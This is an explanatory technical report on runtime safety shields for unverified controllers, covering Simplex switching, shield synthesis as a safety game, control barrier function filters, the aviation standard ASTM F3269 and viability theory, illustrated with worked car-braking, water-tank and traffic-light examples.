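# Runtime safety shields and whether the shield itself survives disturbance

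## What is a runtime shield?

A runtime shield is a protective layer around a controller that has not been fully verified. While the system runs, the shield checks the controller's commands against a stated safety property and blocks, corrects or replaces any that would violate it. The property is usually narrow, such as keeping an aircraft above the ground or never giving two crossing roads a green light at the same time. The controller still handles speed, comfort and fuel economy.

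Control engineers call the system under control the plant, whether it is a car, a chemical reactor or a piece of software. The untrusted controller is the one whose commands the shield checks, and "untrusted" means only that there isn't enough evidence of its safety for the job. Many are neural networks, but the term is broader. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives the example of a surgical patient who presses a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify the patient, and the infusion pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

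This pattern usually goes by "run time assurance" in aviation, "safety filter" in control theory, and "shield" in formal methods and reinforcement learning. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote et al., 2021) lists uses in road vehicles, walking robots, spacecraft, manipulator arms and aircraft propulsion.

### Why not verify the controller itself?

Some failures are too rare to rule out by testing. Hobbs and colleagues put "extremely improbable" failures in commercial aviation at one in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to log that many.

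Tests done before deployment are less reliable for controllers that change in service. In *Towards Run-time Assurance of Advanced Propulsion Algorithms*, Wong, Schierman and colleagues worked with a NASA jet-engine controller that estimates thrust from an onboard model because no sensor on the engine measures it. The controller retunes the model as the engine wears, so on an old engine it no longer computes quite what it did when engineers tested it.

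Mathematical proof, the obvious alternative, is often impractical. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) points out that model checking, in which a computer explores all of a design's possible behaviours, often cannot handle a large design and cannot be used when a supplier withholds the source code. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes verifying sophisticated controllers at design time as typically intractable.

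These controllers are still worth using. In *SOTER*, a programming framework for safe robots, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues flew a drone around four waypoints with an off-the-shelf flight controller and around a figure of eight with a learned one. Both controllers performed well for most of the course, but at speed the off-the-shelf one occasionally overshot into areas with obstacles. Banning it would prevent those errors but also lose its good performance the rest of the time.

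Sha calls his solution "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with a sorting program. Suppose an engineer can prove that a slow, simple sorting routine is correct but can't prove anything about a fast, complicated one. She runs the fast one in a wrapper that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or alter them, and she sets a time limit. She then checks in one quick pass that the list is in order. If the fast routine is late or its result is wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead. The combined program is provably correct no matter which fast routine she uses.

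The safety proof does not depend on the untrusted controller, which is the complicated part of the system. Hobbs and colleagues present this as the main advantage of a shield, because the proof gets no harder as the controller grows and engineers need not repeat it when they update the controller.

### Safe now and already lost

A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can say whether it is the right one. Sha proposes checking the state the command would lead to instead. Even a wrong command may go ahead if the simple controller could still cope with that state.

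This requires two sets of states. The safe set contains every state that satisfies the safety property at that moment. The recoverable set contains only the states from which the simple, trusted backup controller can keep the plant inside the safe set from then on.

Hobbs and colleagues show the difference with a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it is in the safe set. It is also lost: to stop in that distance it would have to slow down at about 167 times the acceleration of gravity. For a car that can only brake, the condition is simple. With distance *d* to the wall, speed *v* and braking deceleration *a*, the car is recoverable when

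*d* ≥ *v*² / (2*a*).

If the brakes can take off 8 metres per second every second, a car at 100 miles per hour needs about 125 metres.

The recoverable set belongs to a particular backup controller. Give the same car a gentle backup that brakes at half strength, and it needs 250 metres. At 180 metres some controller could still save the car, but this backup could not. Theorists call the largest set of states from which *some* control can satisfy the constraints for ever the viability kernel, and a real shield usually has to work with something smaller. (The vocabulary is a trap for anyone who goes on to the literature: Hobbs and colleagues call the safe set the "constraint set", and their "safe set" is close to the recoverable set.)

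### One command through the four parts

*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of NASA recommendations for civil aviation, divides a shield into four functions: input assurance, monitoring, decision logic and a backup. In a made-up example of how they work together, a learned controller is driving a car at 20 metres per second towards a stationary truck 30 metres ahead, and it commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The shield checks ten times a second, and its backup controller brakes at 8 metres per second squared.

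Before the shield evaluates a command, it checks that the speed and distance readings from the sensors are valid, agree with one another and reach the right destination.

The monitor then calculates that, after one tenth of a second, the command would put the car 27.99 metres from the truck, travelling at 20.2 metres per second. The backup would need 25.5 metres to stop the car from there. The state is therefore recoverable, and the decision logic passes the command on unchanged.

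A tenth of a second later, the learned controller sends the same command again, but the state of the plant has changed. The command would now leave the car 25.96 metres from the truck with a stopping distance of 26.01 metres. The decision logic switches to the backup controller, which brakes at once and stops the car about two and a half metres short of the truck.

Many monitors are simpler than this. In Wong and colleagues' simulated jet engine, the monitor compared sensed values with fixed limits: fan speed below 4,200 revolutions per minute, core speed below 12,200 revolutions per minute, compressor discharge pressure below 433 pounds per square inch, and some margins against stall. It also compared the onboard model's estimates with the engine's true values and allowed a 1% discrepancy. When a value crossed its limit, a true-or-false signal flipped and control switched to a conventional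 engine controller, which regulates a pressure ratio that sensors can measure.

### Observing and enforcing

A shield needs more than a monitor. Brat and Pai use "runtime monitoring" to mean observing a running system, and "runtime verification" to mean much the same thing. They use "runtime assurance" only when the monitor also triggers a response, and they count a warning alarm as a response. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety for learned models that predict a robot's surroundings, defines runtime assurance more strictly. It requires a backup and a condition for switching to it, so an alarm is not enough.

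The narrower definition is better here because an alarm protects the plant only if somebody acts on it. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9 G in May 2016. As the turn became a dive, he did not respond to cockpit warnings or his instructor's radio calls, and an automatic system called Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up.

### Switching to a backup: the Simplex architecture

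The oldest of the three main forms of shield came from a problem in factories. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995), written at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, described plants where staff were afraid to improve the software. In one anecdote, a research department had found a better process, but the line manager did not want to adopt it because the technician who wrote the control code had left and the last attempt to change the code had stopped production.

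The usual protection, several identical computers that vote, did not help. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the rest outvote the upgraded ones, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the upgrade makes the system fail. Simplex avoids this problem by letting the controllers differ. The new controller may behave quite differently from the old one as long as the plant stays within agreed limits. If the plant leaves those limits, a trusted controller takes over. The team demonstrated this with an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on its end, and invited audiences to put bugs into the software that was balancing it. They reported that the audience could improve the control but not degrade it. A pendulum is a small plant, but the audience could change the application software however they liked.

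Three years later, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a vapour-deposition process used in semiconductor manufacturing. Sha's 2001 paper named the principle, and Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, summarises the architecture as a switch between a high-assurance and a high-performance subsystem. Sha's favourite practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller was new and complex, while its secondary controller reused control laws from the 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The aircraft is meant to stay within the region that the older laws can handle.

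Later work has mostly focused on the switch. Desai and colleagues found that existing designs had no principled way to hand control back, so one intervention could keep a robot off its better controller for longer than necessary. Their framework, SOTER, returns control once the plant is well inside the safe region. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends the check beyond collisions by requiring that a high-level driving command also leave the car able to finish its mission, with its checkpoints still within reach and enough of its budget left.

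### Correcting discrete outputs: shield synthesis

Bloem and colleagues started from digital hardware, where outputs are on or off and there may be no second controller to switch to. Their example is a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The real controller may be very complex, with pedestrian buttons, car sensors and links to other lights, but only a few rules are critical. The two roads must never have green at the same time. If an emergency vehicle approaches, both must have red. The light may not switch green from one road to the other without first showing red to both.

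For the first two rules the shield is a scrap of logic. Write *p* for "emergency vehicle approaching", and *h* and *f* for "highway green" and "farm road green". The shield replaces the outputs with

*h*′ = not *p* and *h*
*f*′ = not *p* and not *h* and *f*.

When the controller obeys the rules, these formulas return its output unchanged. When it sends green for both roads, they keep the highway green and change the farm road to red. The third rule concerns a sequence, so its shield must also store which road last had green.

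A circuit that always showed red to everyone would satisfy all three rules, so Bloem and colleagues require minimum interference as well as correctness. The shield may change an output only when necessary, and then as little as possible. They also distinguish their shields from earlier enforcement methods that halt an offending program or delay its actions until they are known to be safe. A traffic light must always show something, so the shield has to correct outputs immediately, without knowing what comes next. An algorithm builds the shield from the rules alone, so the same shield works with any controller.

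### Minimally changing continuous commands: safety filters

Throttle, torque and steering angle vary continuously, so a shield can adjust a command slightly instead of replacing it outright. Hobbs and colleagues describe this kind of filter as a function that takes the plant's state and the desired command *u*_des and returns an actual command *u*_act. The filter must keep the plant safe and, subject to that, keep *u*_act as close to *u*_des as possible.

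In the car example, the switching shield replaced an acceleration of 2 with full braking at 8 at the second check. A filter would instead choose the nearest acceptable command, an acceleration of about 1.8. That keeps the car recoverable, but a tenth of a second later the only acceptable command is full braking. For a smooth ride, a practical filter has to start easing off earlier.

Filtering and switching overlap. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, treats Simplex as one kind of action filtering, alongside predictive filters that let a command through only if a workable backup trajectory would still exist afterwards. Such filters assess the untrusted controller's plan only through the backup manoeuvre, a weakness that *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) identifies in the three methods it compares. A poor backup can therefore make the filter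 reject a good plan, as the gentle brakes did at 180 metres.

### The aviation standard

Aviation has a published standard for runtime shields. The standards body ASTM International released the first edition in 2017 for unmanned aircraft, and the November 2021 edition, ASTM F3269-21, covers aircraft systems more generally. According to Brat and Pai, the standard sets requirements and practices for using a shield to keep complex aircraft functions within bounds.

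In *ASTM F3269*, written while the standard's second edition was still in draft, working group members Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe the familiar parts of a shield under other names: Input Manager, Safety Monitor, RTA Switch and Recovery Function. At every point where the untrusted controller is to operate, there must be a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designer must build it or forbid operation there. The shield's parts must also meet the assurance level that the untrusted function would otherwise have needed, so the shield for a safety-critical function must be built to the strictest level.

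How far this relaxes the requirements on the untrusted controller is disputed. Brat and Pai read the standard as allowing functions that have not gone through the traditional development process, though it also includes a warning against using a shield to make up for poor design. They recommend keeping all of the controller's obligations, because the controller and the shield may interact to create hazards that neither shows alone. This caution seems right, if only because a controller that misbehaves often will frequently depend on its shield.

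### Two separate questions

Most of the theory concerns whether the shield's design keeps the plant safe. Under a sound design, the plant stays in the safe set if the readings are right and every part runs as intended.

The shield's guarantee holds only if the shield itself keeps working. Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it functions correctly despite the faults the designers foresaw. *Physical AI* adds two more conditions, fresh estimates of the plant's state and a fallback for when the filter's own calculation fails. The literature often assumes that such conditions are met. Desai and colleagues assume trustworthy state estimates, and Maderbacher and colleagues complain that many papers on Simplex assume a verified backup controller, without which the guarantee no longer holds.

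The shield stopped the car short of the truck using a correct distance reading. If the reading had been three metres too long, the shield would have braked two checks later, and the car would have hit the truck at about 6.5 metres per second, even though the shield's logic was correct.

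## How does a shield decide when to intervene, and what is proved about it?

A shield has to intervene while a safe way forward still exists, and designs differ mainly in how they find the last moment when one does. Shield synthesis computes in advance whether a safe way forward exists from each state of a small discrete model. Simplex and its relatives check whether one particular backup controller could still keep the system safe. Control barrier functions instead require every command to satisfy an inequality.

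### The safety game

Shield synthesis treats the future as a game between two players. The system chooses commands, and the environment chooses everything the system doesn't control, such as demand, weather and other traffic. The system loses if the plant ever reaches an unsafe state. The environment need not actually be hostile, since a strategy that beats a hostile environment also works against an indifferent one. Bloem and colleagues call the states from which the system can win the "winning region".

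A made-up water tank is small enough to solve by hand. Its level runs from 0 to 5. Level 0 is unsafe because the pump runs dry, and level 5 because the tank overflows. In each step, one unit flows in if the valve is open, and the environment determines whether one unit or none flows out. A command to open or close the valve takes effect one step later. What happens next therefore depends on both the level and the valve's current position, and there are eight safe combinations of the two.

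The computation begins with all eight, *W*₀, and throws out the ones that the system cannot defend. Each round applies the same test:

*W*ₙ₊₁ = the states in *W*ₙ that have some command leading back into *W*ₙ whatever the environment does.

The procedure stops when a round removes no states. The remaining set is a fixed point, since another round would leave it unchanged. It is the greatest fixed point because the procedure started with every state and removed only those that cannot belong to any fixed point.

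The first round removes (4, open), because water will flow in during this step whatever the controller commands now, and the tank overflows if none flows out. It also removes (1, closed), because no water flows in and the tank runs dry if a unit flows out. The second round removes no more states, so the remaining six form the winning region. The shield must block any command that could lead from one of them to (4, open) or (1, closed).

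| Level, valve | Possible next levels | Command to block |
|---|---|---|
| 1, open | 1 or 2 | close |
| 2, open | 2 or 3 | none |
| 3, open | 3 or 4 | open |
| 2, closed | 1 or 2 | close |
| 3, closed | 2 or 3 | none |
| 4, closed | 3 or 4 | open |

When the tank is at level 3 with the valve open, the shield forbids another "open", two steps before the tank could overflow. A simpler monitor that sent the close command at level 4 would be one step too late.

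In this tank, the shield leaves the untrusted controller some freedom. If only levels 1 to 3 were safe, four states would remain, each with exactly one permitted command, and the shield would in effect be the controller. If only levels 1 and 2 were safe, the second round would remove the last two states, and no shield could exist. However, a shield that learned each step's outflow before choosing its command could keep the tank safe forever from either of those two states. Bloem and colleagues give their shields this advantage, because in their games the environment moves first and the system sees that move before it responds.

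Safety follows by induction. Suppose the tank starts in the winning region. Every command that the shield permits keeps it there, whatever the environment does. Since every state in the region is safe, the tank is always in a safe state.

The shield also blocks only the commands that every correct shield must block, which are those that might lead to a state from which the environment can force a violation. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) calls a shield "most permissive" if it allows the largest set of actions in every state. Engineers can install the shield before the controller, where it lists the permitted actions, or after the controller, where it corrects the chosen action (*Towards Responsible AI*, 2025). If they install it after the controller, they must also choose a specific replacement for every blocked action.

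*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) tested a similar tank with an extra rule that the inflow switch must stay in position for three steps after each change. Computing the shield took less than a second. In this small example, learning programs that trained with the shield found the best policy in significantly less time than those without it.

According to *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), the computation needed to build and solve the game grows only in proportion to the number of states, but the number of states multiplies with every component added to the plant. The tank has 12 states, counting the unsafe ones, and ten such tanks together have about 62 billion. Shield synthesis therefore covers only a few critical properties and uses a coarse model.

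### How long may a correction last?

A correction keeps the plant safe, but it can leave the controller's state out of sync with the plant's. Suppose the farm road has green in Bloem and colleagues' traffic light example, and the controller then sends green to both roads. The intended output may have been to leave the farm road on green, or to turn both lights red on the way to a change. The shield can't determine which, so it tracks both possibilities and uses later outputs to narrow them down. Bloem and colleagues describe this policy as "innocent until proved guilty".

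The shield's choice of correction affects whether it must intervene again. If it shows red to both roads, any lawful next output can pass unchanged. If it leaves the farm road on green and the controller next sends green to the highway alone, the shield must intervene again because the lights must pass through red.

A *k*-stabilizing shield limits this kind of knock-on interference. After a violation, it may alter the controller's outputs for at most *k* consecutive steps, including the step of the violation. If the controller violates the rules again during those steps, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the safety rules but no longer tries to keep its outputs close to the controller's. The synthesis program tries *k* = 1 first and raises *k* whenever the game has no solution. For the traffic light, *k* = 1 was enough, and the shield needed only five one-bit memories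 and 41 logic gates.

Often no value of *k* is enough. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a drone mission. A drone has flown to waypoint 12, inside a restricted zone that it must leave within two steps. The planner orders it to stay, so the shield sends it to waypoint 15 instead. The planner continues to issue commands as if the drone were at 12. When the operator asks for waypoint 13, the planner sends a command that would be fine from 12, but there is no direct route from 15, so the shield has to send the drone through 14. The operator then asks for 12 again. The planner now issues commands as if the drone were at 13, and the shield has to send it back through 15. A single violation can therefore leave the planner working from the wrong position indefinitely.

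The trouble is that *k*-stabilization requires the shield to catch up within *k* steps whatever the controller does next, even if the controller is designed to prolong the disagreement. The planner isn't designed to do that, but a series of ordinary requests has the same effect.

An admissible shield enforces every safety rule at every step, but it does not always guarantee a limit on how long it interferes. Where some shield could guarantee recovery in a fixed number of steps, the admissible shield guarantees it in the fewest possible. Elsewhere it picks the correction that would end the disagreement soonest if the controller cooperated. For example, if the drone is at 14, the planner believes it is at 13 and the operator asks it to wait at 13, the shield can use the pause to bring the two positions back into agreement. It can also handle further violations during the recovery and still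 continue recovering.

Discrete shields have another problem when their yes-or-no variables represent measured quantities. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from an engine controller. One variable records whether the error in the air-fuel ratio is below 0.2, and another whether it is below 0.02. An ordinary shield could correct the second to "yes" and leave the first at "no", but no error can be both less than 0.02 and at least 0.2. The paper's method rules out such combinations while it solves the game, so that every correction can be matched by a real value.

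### Switching while the backup can still cope

For plants with continuous positions and speeds, the winning region usually takes a lot of computation to find. Simplex avoids most of that computation by checking only whether the backup controller could keep the plant safe. The backup can be very simple. In Auto GCAS, as Hobbs and colleagues describe it, the backup is a predefined roll followed by a pull.

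The shield leaves the untrusted controller in charge only if the plant will still be in the recoverable set at the next check.

The words "at the next check" matter. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with a backup that brakes at 5 metres per second squared, needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. Suppose the shield checks every tenth of a second whether the distance left is at least 40 metres. With 40.5 metres left, the car passes the check. The untrusted controller then accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, the engine's maximum, and at the next check the car has 38.5 metres left but needs 41.2 to stop.

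The shield has to allow for the worst that can happen before it looks again. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to do this, which is to shrink the recoverable set by a margin based on the time between checks and the fastest rate at which the state can change. With speed *v*, braking *b*, greatest acceleration *a* and time *T* between checks, the car may stay under the untrusted controller only if the distance *d* satisfies

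*d* ≥ *vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)² / (2*b*).

The first two terms add up to the distance the car covers before the next check, about 2.0 metres. The last term is the distance it needs to stop from its new speed of 20.3 metres per second, about 41.2 metres. The total is 43.2 metres. If the shield checked only twice a second, the car would need 56.6 metres.

This rule is based on the worst possible command, although the shield could read the actual one. If the untrusted controller commands the car to hold its speed, the car needs 42 metres instead of 43.2. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) checks the predicted result of the actual command, as the shield in the truck example did. Predicting the result takes more computation than using a fixed margin, but it interferes less with the controller.

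Switching between two controllers too quickly can make a plant unstable, even if each controller is stable alone. To prevent this, the rule for switching back in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* keeps the backup in control for a minimum "dwell time", long enough for the plant to settle, before the other controller may return.

One formula can describe the recoverable set of a car braking in a straight line. For most plants nobody knows the exact set, so engineers use a smaller one that they can describe. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes designs that use an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in the space of states, and let the complex controller run while the plant stays inside it. States outside the ellipsoid may well be recoverable, but the shield intervenes there too. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time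 Identification* (2026) compares several current switching rules and finds that they all depend on how well the designer can characterise this region.

### Simulating the backup

Another approach is to test the backup at every step instead of using the region. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) does this for learned controllers. When the learned controller proposes a command, the shield predicts the resulting state and simulates the backup from there for up to *N* steps. If the simulated plant stays safe and ends in an invariant set, where the backup can keep it safe indefinitely, the shield allows the command. If not, the backup takes over from the present state, which the previous simulation showed to be recoverable.

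For a car, the invariant set can be "stationary and clear of the wall", and the simulation has to run long enough to reach it. Suppose the car is 31 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, and the shield simulates only two seconds of braking. It finds no collision, but after those two seconds the car is one metre from the wall and still moving at 10 metres per second. A full stop takes four seconds, or 40 checks, so the horizon must be at least that long.

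Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, replace the single backup manoeuvre with a search. Their filter samples many possible command sequences from the predicted state, each ending in a safe invariant set. If at least one is safe throughout, the filter passes the controller's command and stores the best sequence. If none is, it carries out the next command of the stored sequence. When that sequence runs out, the plant has reached the invariant set, and a known command keeps it there. The paper proves by induction that the filter holds a complete plan that ends safely at every step.

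When a shield searches for a safe plan by random sampling, a poor search can cause needless interventions but not missed ones. A sampled plan that works in the model is enough to show that the next state is recoverable. If the search finds no such plan, the shield intervenes, even though one may exist. Park and colleagues limit these needless interventions by guaranteeing that, when the filter overrides a command, the probability of drawing a safe sequence was at most a chosen small number.

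A time limit works the same way. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* suggests treating a check that runs out of time as one that failed to show that the system can recover. The backup then takes over, perhaps unnecessarily.

The guarantee is weaker when the shield has to learn its model from data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a model that gives an uncertainty range with each prediction. The shield counts a state as recoverable if the backup would return the plant to the invariant set within *N* steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof has the same structure as before, except that the return is now probable rather than certain.

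Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, let the untrusted controller take the plant outside the region that the backup can handle, provided it first submits a sequence of commands that the shield can verify will bring the plant back. They tested this on a one-tenth scale car that had to be moving faster than 2 metres per second when it passed a clock tower, a rule from the film *Back to the Future*.

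The backup could only brake to a halt before the tower. That works at low speed and far from the tower, but closer in, braking would break the rule and the safe action is to keep accelerating. The team delayed a human driver's commands by 250 milliseconds so that the shield could examine them as a short plan. When the driver submitted a plan that would pass the tower fast enough, the shield let the car leave the region where braking works. The driver then submitted commands that might have made the car too slow, so the shield rejected them and carried out the stored plan, and the car passed the tower fast enough.

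### Control barrier functions

Switching to the backup is abrupt. The car above drives freely until it is about 43 metres from the wall, then brakes as hard as the backup can. A control barrier function lets a filter intervene earlier and more gently.

*Control Barrier Functions* (2019) treats safety as forward invariance: a plant that starts in the set never leaves it. The designer chooses a function *h* of the plant's state *x* that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside, so that *h* works as a safety margin. Suppose the plant changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the command. In its simplest form, the condition on the command is

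∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −α *h*(*x*).

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes under the command *u*, and α is a positive constant. The condition allows a large margin to shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and a margin of zero not at all. The function *h* is a control barrier function if every state in the set has an available command that satisfies this condition.

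Like other safety filters, this one picks the acceptable command closest to *u*_des:

*u*_act = the *u* that minimises ‖*u* − *u*_des‖² subject to the inequality above.

This is a quadratic program because it minimises a squared distance under constraints that are linear in the unknown. Computers can solve small quadratic programs many times a second.

For the car, a suitable margin is the distance left over after a full stop, *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*). Its rate of change is −*v*(1 + *u*/*b*), where *u* is the acceleration, and for a moving car the condition becomes

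*u* ≤ *b*(α*h*/*v* − 1).

With α = 1 per second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second has a margin of 20 metres when it is 60 metres from the wall, and the filter forbids any acceleration. At the same speed, the filter requires braking at 2.5 metres per second squared at 50 metres and the full 5 at 40 metres. A larger α makes the intervention later and more abrupt. With α = 5, the filter would allow acceleration at this speed until the car was 44 metres away, which is close to what the switching shield does.

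The set stays invariant because the inequality limits how fast the margin can disappear. If *h* starts at *h*(0) and never shrinks faster than α times its own size, then after time *t* it is at least *h*(0)*e*^(−α*t*). That number approaches zero but never falls below it. (When *h* is negative the same inequality forces it to rise, which is useful for a plant that has somehow got outside the set.)

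Earlier barrier methods required that the margin never shrink. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) calls this too restrictive in the interior of the set. In the car example, the margin changes at the rate −*v*(1 + *u*/*b*). When the car is moving, this rate is nonnegative only if *u* ≤ −*b*, so the car would have to brake at full strength even a kilometre from the wall.

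Choosing *h* is the hard part, and Park and colleagues describe finding a barrier function in general as "a nontrivial challenge". Plain distance to the wall does not work because it shrinks at the rate *v* whatever the car does with its accelerator at that instant. The command therefore does not appear in the inequality, and the filter has nothing to adjust. The stopping-distance formula works because it already contains a backup manoeuvre.

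The proof also requires the plant's path to exist, because it follows *h* along that path. Standard theorems guarantee a path only if the command varies smoothly enough with the state. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which the quadratic program produces such a command. In *Strong Invariance Using Control Barrier Functions*, Usevitch, Garg and Panagou (2020) prove that several sets can remain invariant at once even if the command jumps, provided the optimization has a solution and the filter's choice meets a mild technical condition.

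This proof requires the inequality to hold at every instant, but a digital filter checks it only at intervals, so the guarantee can fail in practice. If the car is standing still one centimetre from the wall, its margin isn't shrinking at that instant, and the filter will approve any acceleration. At 3 metres per second squared, the car would travel 1.5 centimetres before the next check a tenth of a second later, enough to hit the wall. A continuous filter would have corrected the command as soon as the car began to move.

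Park and colleagues give a version for systems that run in steps. It requires the margin at the next step to exceed a fixed fraction of the current margin. The filter predicts the margin one step ahead and rejects a command that would make it negative.

### Safe for ever, finished never

All these proofs concern what the plant must avoid and do not guarantee that it gets anything done. Abate and colleagues restrict their method to safety properties for this reason. Any violation of a safety property shows up after a finite time, and no later behaviour can repair it. "Never hit the wall" is a safety property, but "eventually reach the depot" is not, because a robot that hasn't arrived yet might still arrive.

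Sharpless and colleagues (2026) show in *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* that a filter can fail at the second kind of goal without making any mistake. In their example, the plant can move to either of two states, 0 and 1, in one step, and the goal is to reach 1 eventually. The filter intervenes only when a command would make the goal impossible. If the controller always chooses 0, the goal remains possible because 1 is always one step away, so the filter never intervenes and the plant stays at 0 for ever.

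A deadline removes the difficulty, because "reach 1 within ten steps" is a safety property and the filter will force the move on the last possible step. The problem also arises in richer tasks. In a simulated grid world with two cooperating agents, So and colleagues found that a filter that only prevented collisions and kept the agents within communication range left them safe but deadlocked, with their task unfinished. With a filter that enforced the whole task specification, the agents completed the task.

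### Six assumptions behind the proofs

The proofs differ in their mathematics but rest on much the same conditions.

1. The shield has true and timely information. Each induction starts from the state that the plant is actually in. The tank with two safe levels also shows that the timing alone can matter, since it has a shield only if news of the outflow arrives before the command goes out.

2. The model bounds the world. The tank's environment may draw off at most one unit per step. If it drew two at level 2 with the valve closed, the tank would run dry although the shield had made no error. Abate and colleagues' theorem covers any disturbance within a stated range, however unlikely, and none outside it.

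3. The actuators have enough authority. If the car's brakes manage 4 metres per second squared instead of 5, it needs 50 metres to stop and not 40. In a barrier filter the same shortage can leave the quadratic program with no solution, and so with no command to send.

4. The shield executes at every step. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the original Simplex design protects the plant only from faults in the complex controller. If a fault in the operating system crashes the decision logic or the backup, the guarantee no longer holds.

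5. The code matches the design. The theorems are about algorithms and idealised arithmetic, and a programmer still has to turn them into software or circuits. Bloem and colleagues narrow this gap by generating the circuit automatically, and their tool can pass it to a separate model checker for verification.

6. The plant starts inside the recoverable set. Abate and colleagues state this as a condition of their theorem. Park and colleagues' proof requires the filter to approve the very first command, because until then it has no stored plan to fall back on. A car that is already 30 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second when someone switches the shield on will hit the wall, even if the shield works perfectly from that moment.

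## What does it mean for the shield itself to remain viable?

The proofs about shields assume that the shield runs correctly at every step. Brat and Pai make this a requirement, saying that a shield "must itself be trusted" before anyone deploys it. They mean that it must be fit for its purpose and add no hazards of its own. Their NASA recommendations list the qualities of a dependable shield, six of which concern how it holds up in service. The failures in the right-hand column below are made-up examples for a car.

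| Quality | Brat and Pai's meaning | A failure in the car's shield |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | It continues to deliver correct service | After an hour's driving, the monitor starts to miscalculate |
| Availability | It is ready for service on demand | The backup is still starting up when the monitor calls on it |
| Resilience | It recovers from outages to an acceptable level of service | The shield crashes and stays down |
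| Robustness | It is reliable under well-characterised, bounded perturbations | Ordinary sensor noise makes the monitor miss a wall |
| Stability | It reaches and keeps a desired steady state within a set time | Control flips back and forth between the two controllers |
| Security | It is available, free of improper alterations, and leaks no information | An intruder changes the braking figure that the monitor uses |

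Brat and Pai don't quantify these qualities, and they leave engineers to decide which ones an application needs. A larger problem is that the list describes the shield in isolation from the car's situation. Suppose the car's shield fails for half a second once an hour and always recovers, which makes it resilient and available 99.986% of the time. The outage does no harm on an empty road, but it can be enough to cause a crash if the car is 41 metres from a wall and travelling at 20 metres per second.

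Whether a shield can survive an outage therefore depends on the plant's state when the outage begins. Brat and Pai make a related recommendation that engineers verify that the backup is "correct and safe from any viable system state". The word "viable" has an exact meaning in mathematics.

### Viability theory

Viability theory is the mathematics of staying within limits. Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Viability Theory*, trace it to an attempt in 1976 to translate the title of Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity* into symbols. The translation is

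*x*′(*t*) ∈ *F*(*x*(*t*)) and *x*(*t*) ∈ *K*.

Chance here means that from the state *x*, the system may change at any rate in the set *F*(*x*), so it can have many possible futures. Necessity means that the state has to stay in the constraint set *K*. For a plant, *F*(*x*) contains every rate of change that some command can produce, and *K* is the safe set.

*From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) defines the viability kernel in a form close to this:

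Viab(*K*) = { *x*₀ : some solution that starts at *x*₀ is in *K* at every time *t* ≥ 0 }.

One safe future is enough for a guarantee only if the controller can choose it. Nobody can choose the weather or when a computer crashes, so a guarantee has to cover every possibility for such events. Aubin and colleagues call this worst-case treatment "tychastic", as opposed to stochastic treatment, which works with averages. The water tank's winning region combined the two requirements, because each state in it needed at least one command that would keep the tank safe whatever the outflow.

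A kernel can also be empty. If *K* is closed and bounded and the system follows a differential equation, a theorem in *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* shows that an empty kernel puts a finite limit on how long the system can stay in *K*, whatever state it starts from. That limit may be long, so the system may still operate safely for years, even though it can't be guaranteed to stay safe forever.

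### Adding the shield's condition to the state

An engineer can apply the theory to a shield by treating the shield's condition as part of the state. This report assembles the composite model below from published parts as a tool for analysis, and the model is not an established definition.

The state is a pair (*x*, *m*). The plant's state is *x*, as before, and *m* is the condition of the shield:

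- Working: the shield checks every command and can pass, correct or replace it.
- Failed unnoticed: the untrusted controller's commands go straight to the plant, and nothing responds.
- Failed and noticed: something outside the failed part, such as a spring-loaded brake, can act.
- Recovering: the shield is restarting, and the plant gets whatever commands the designer has arranged for that interval.

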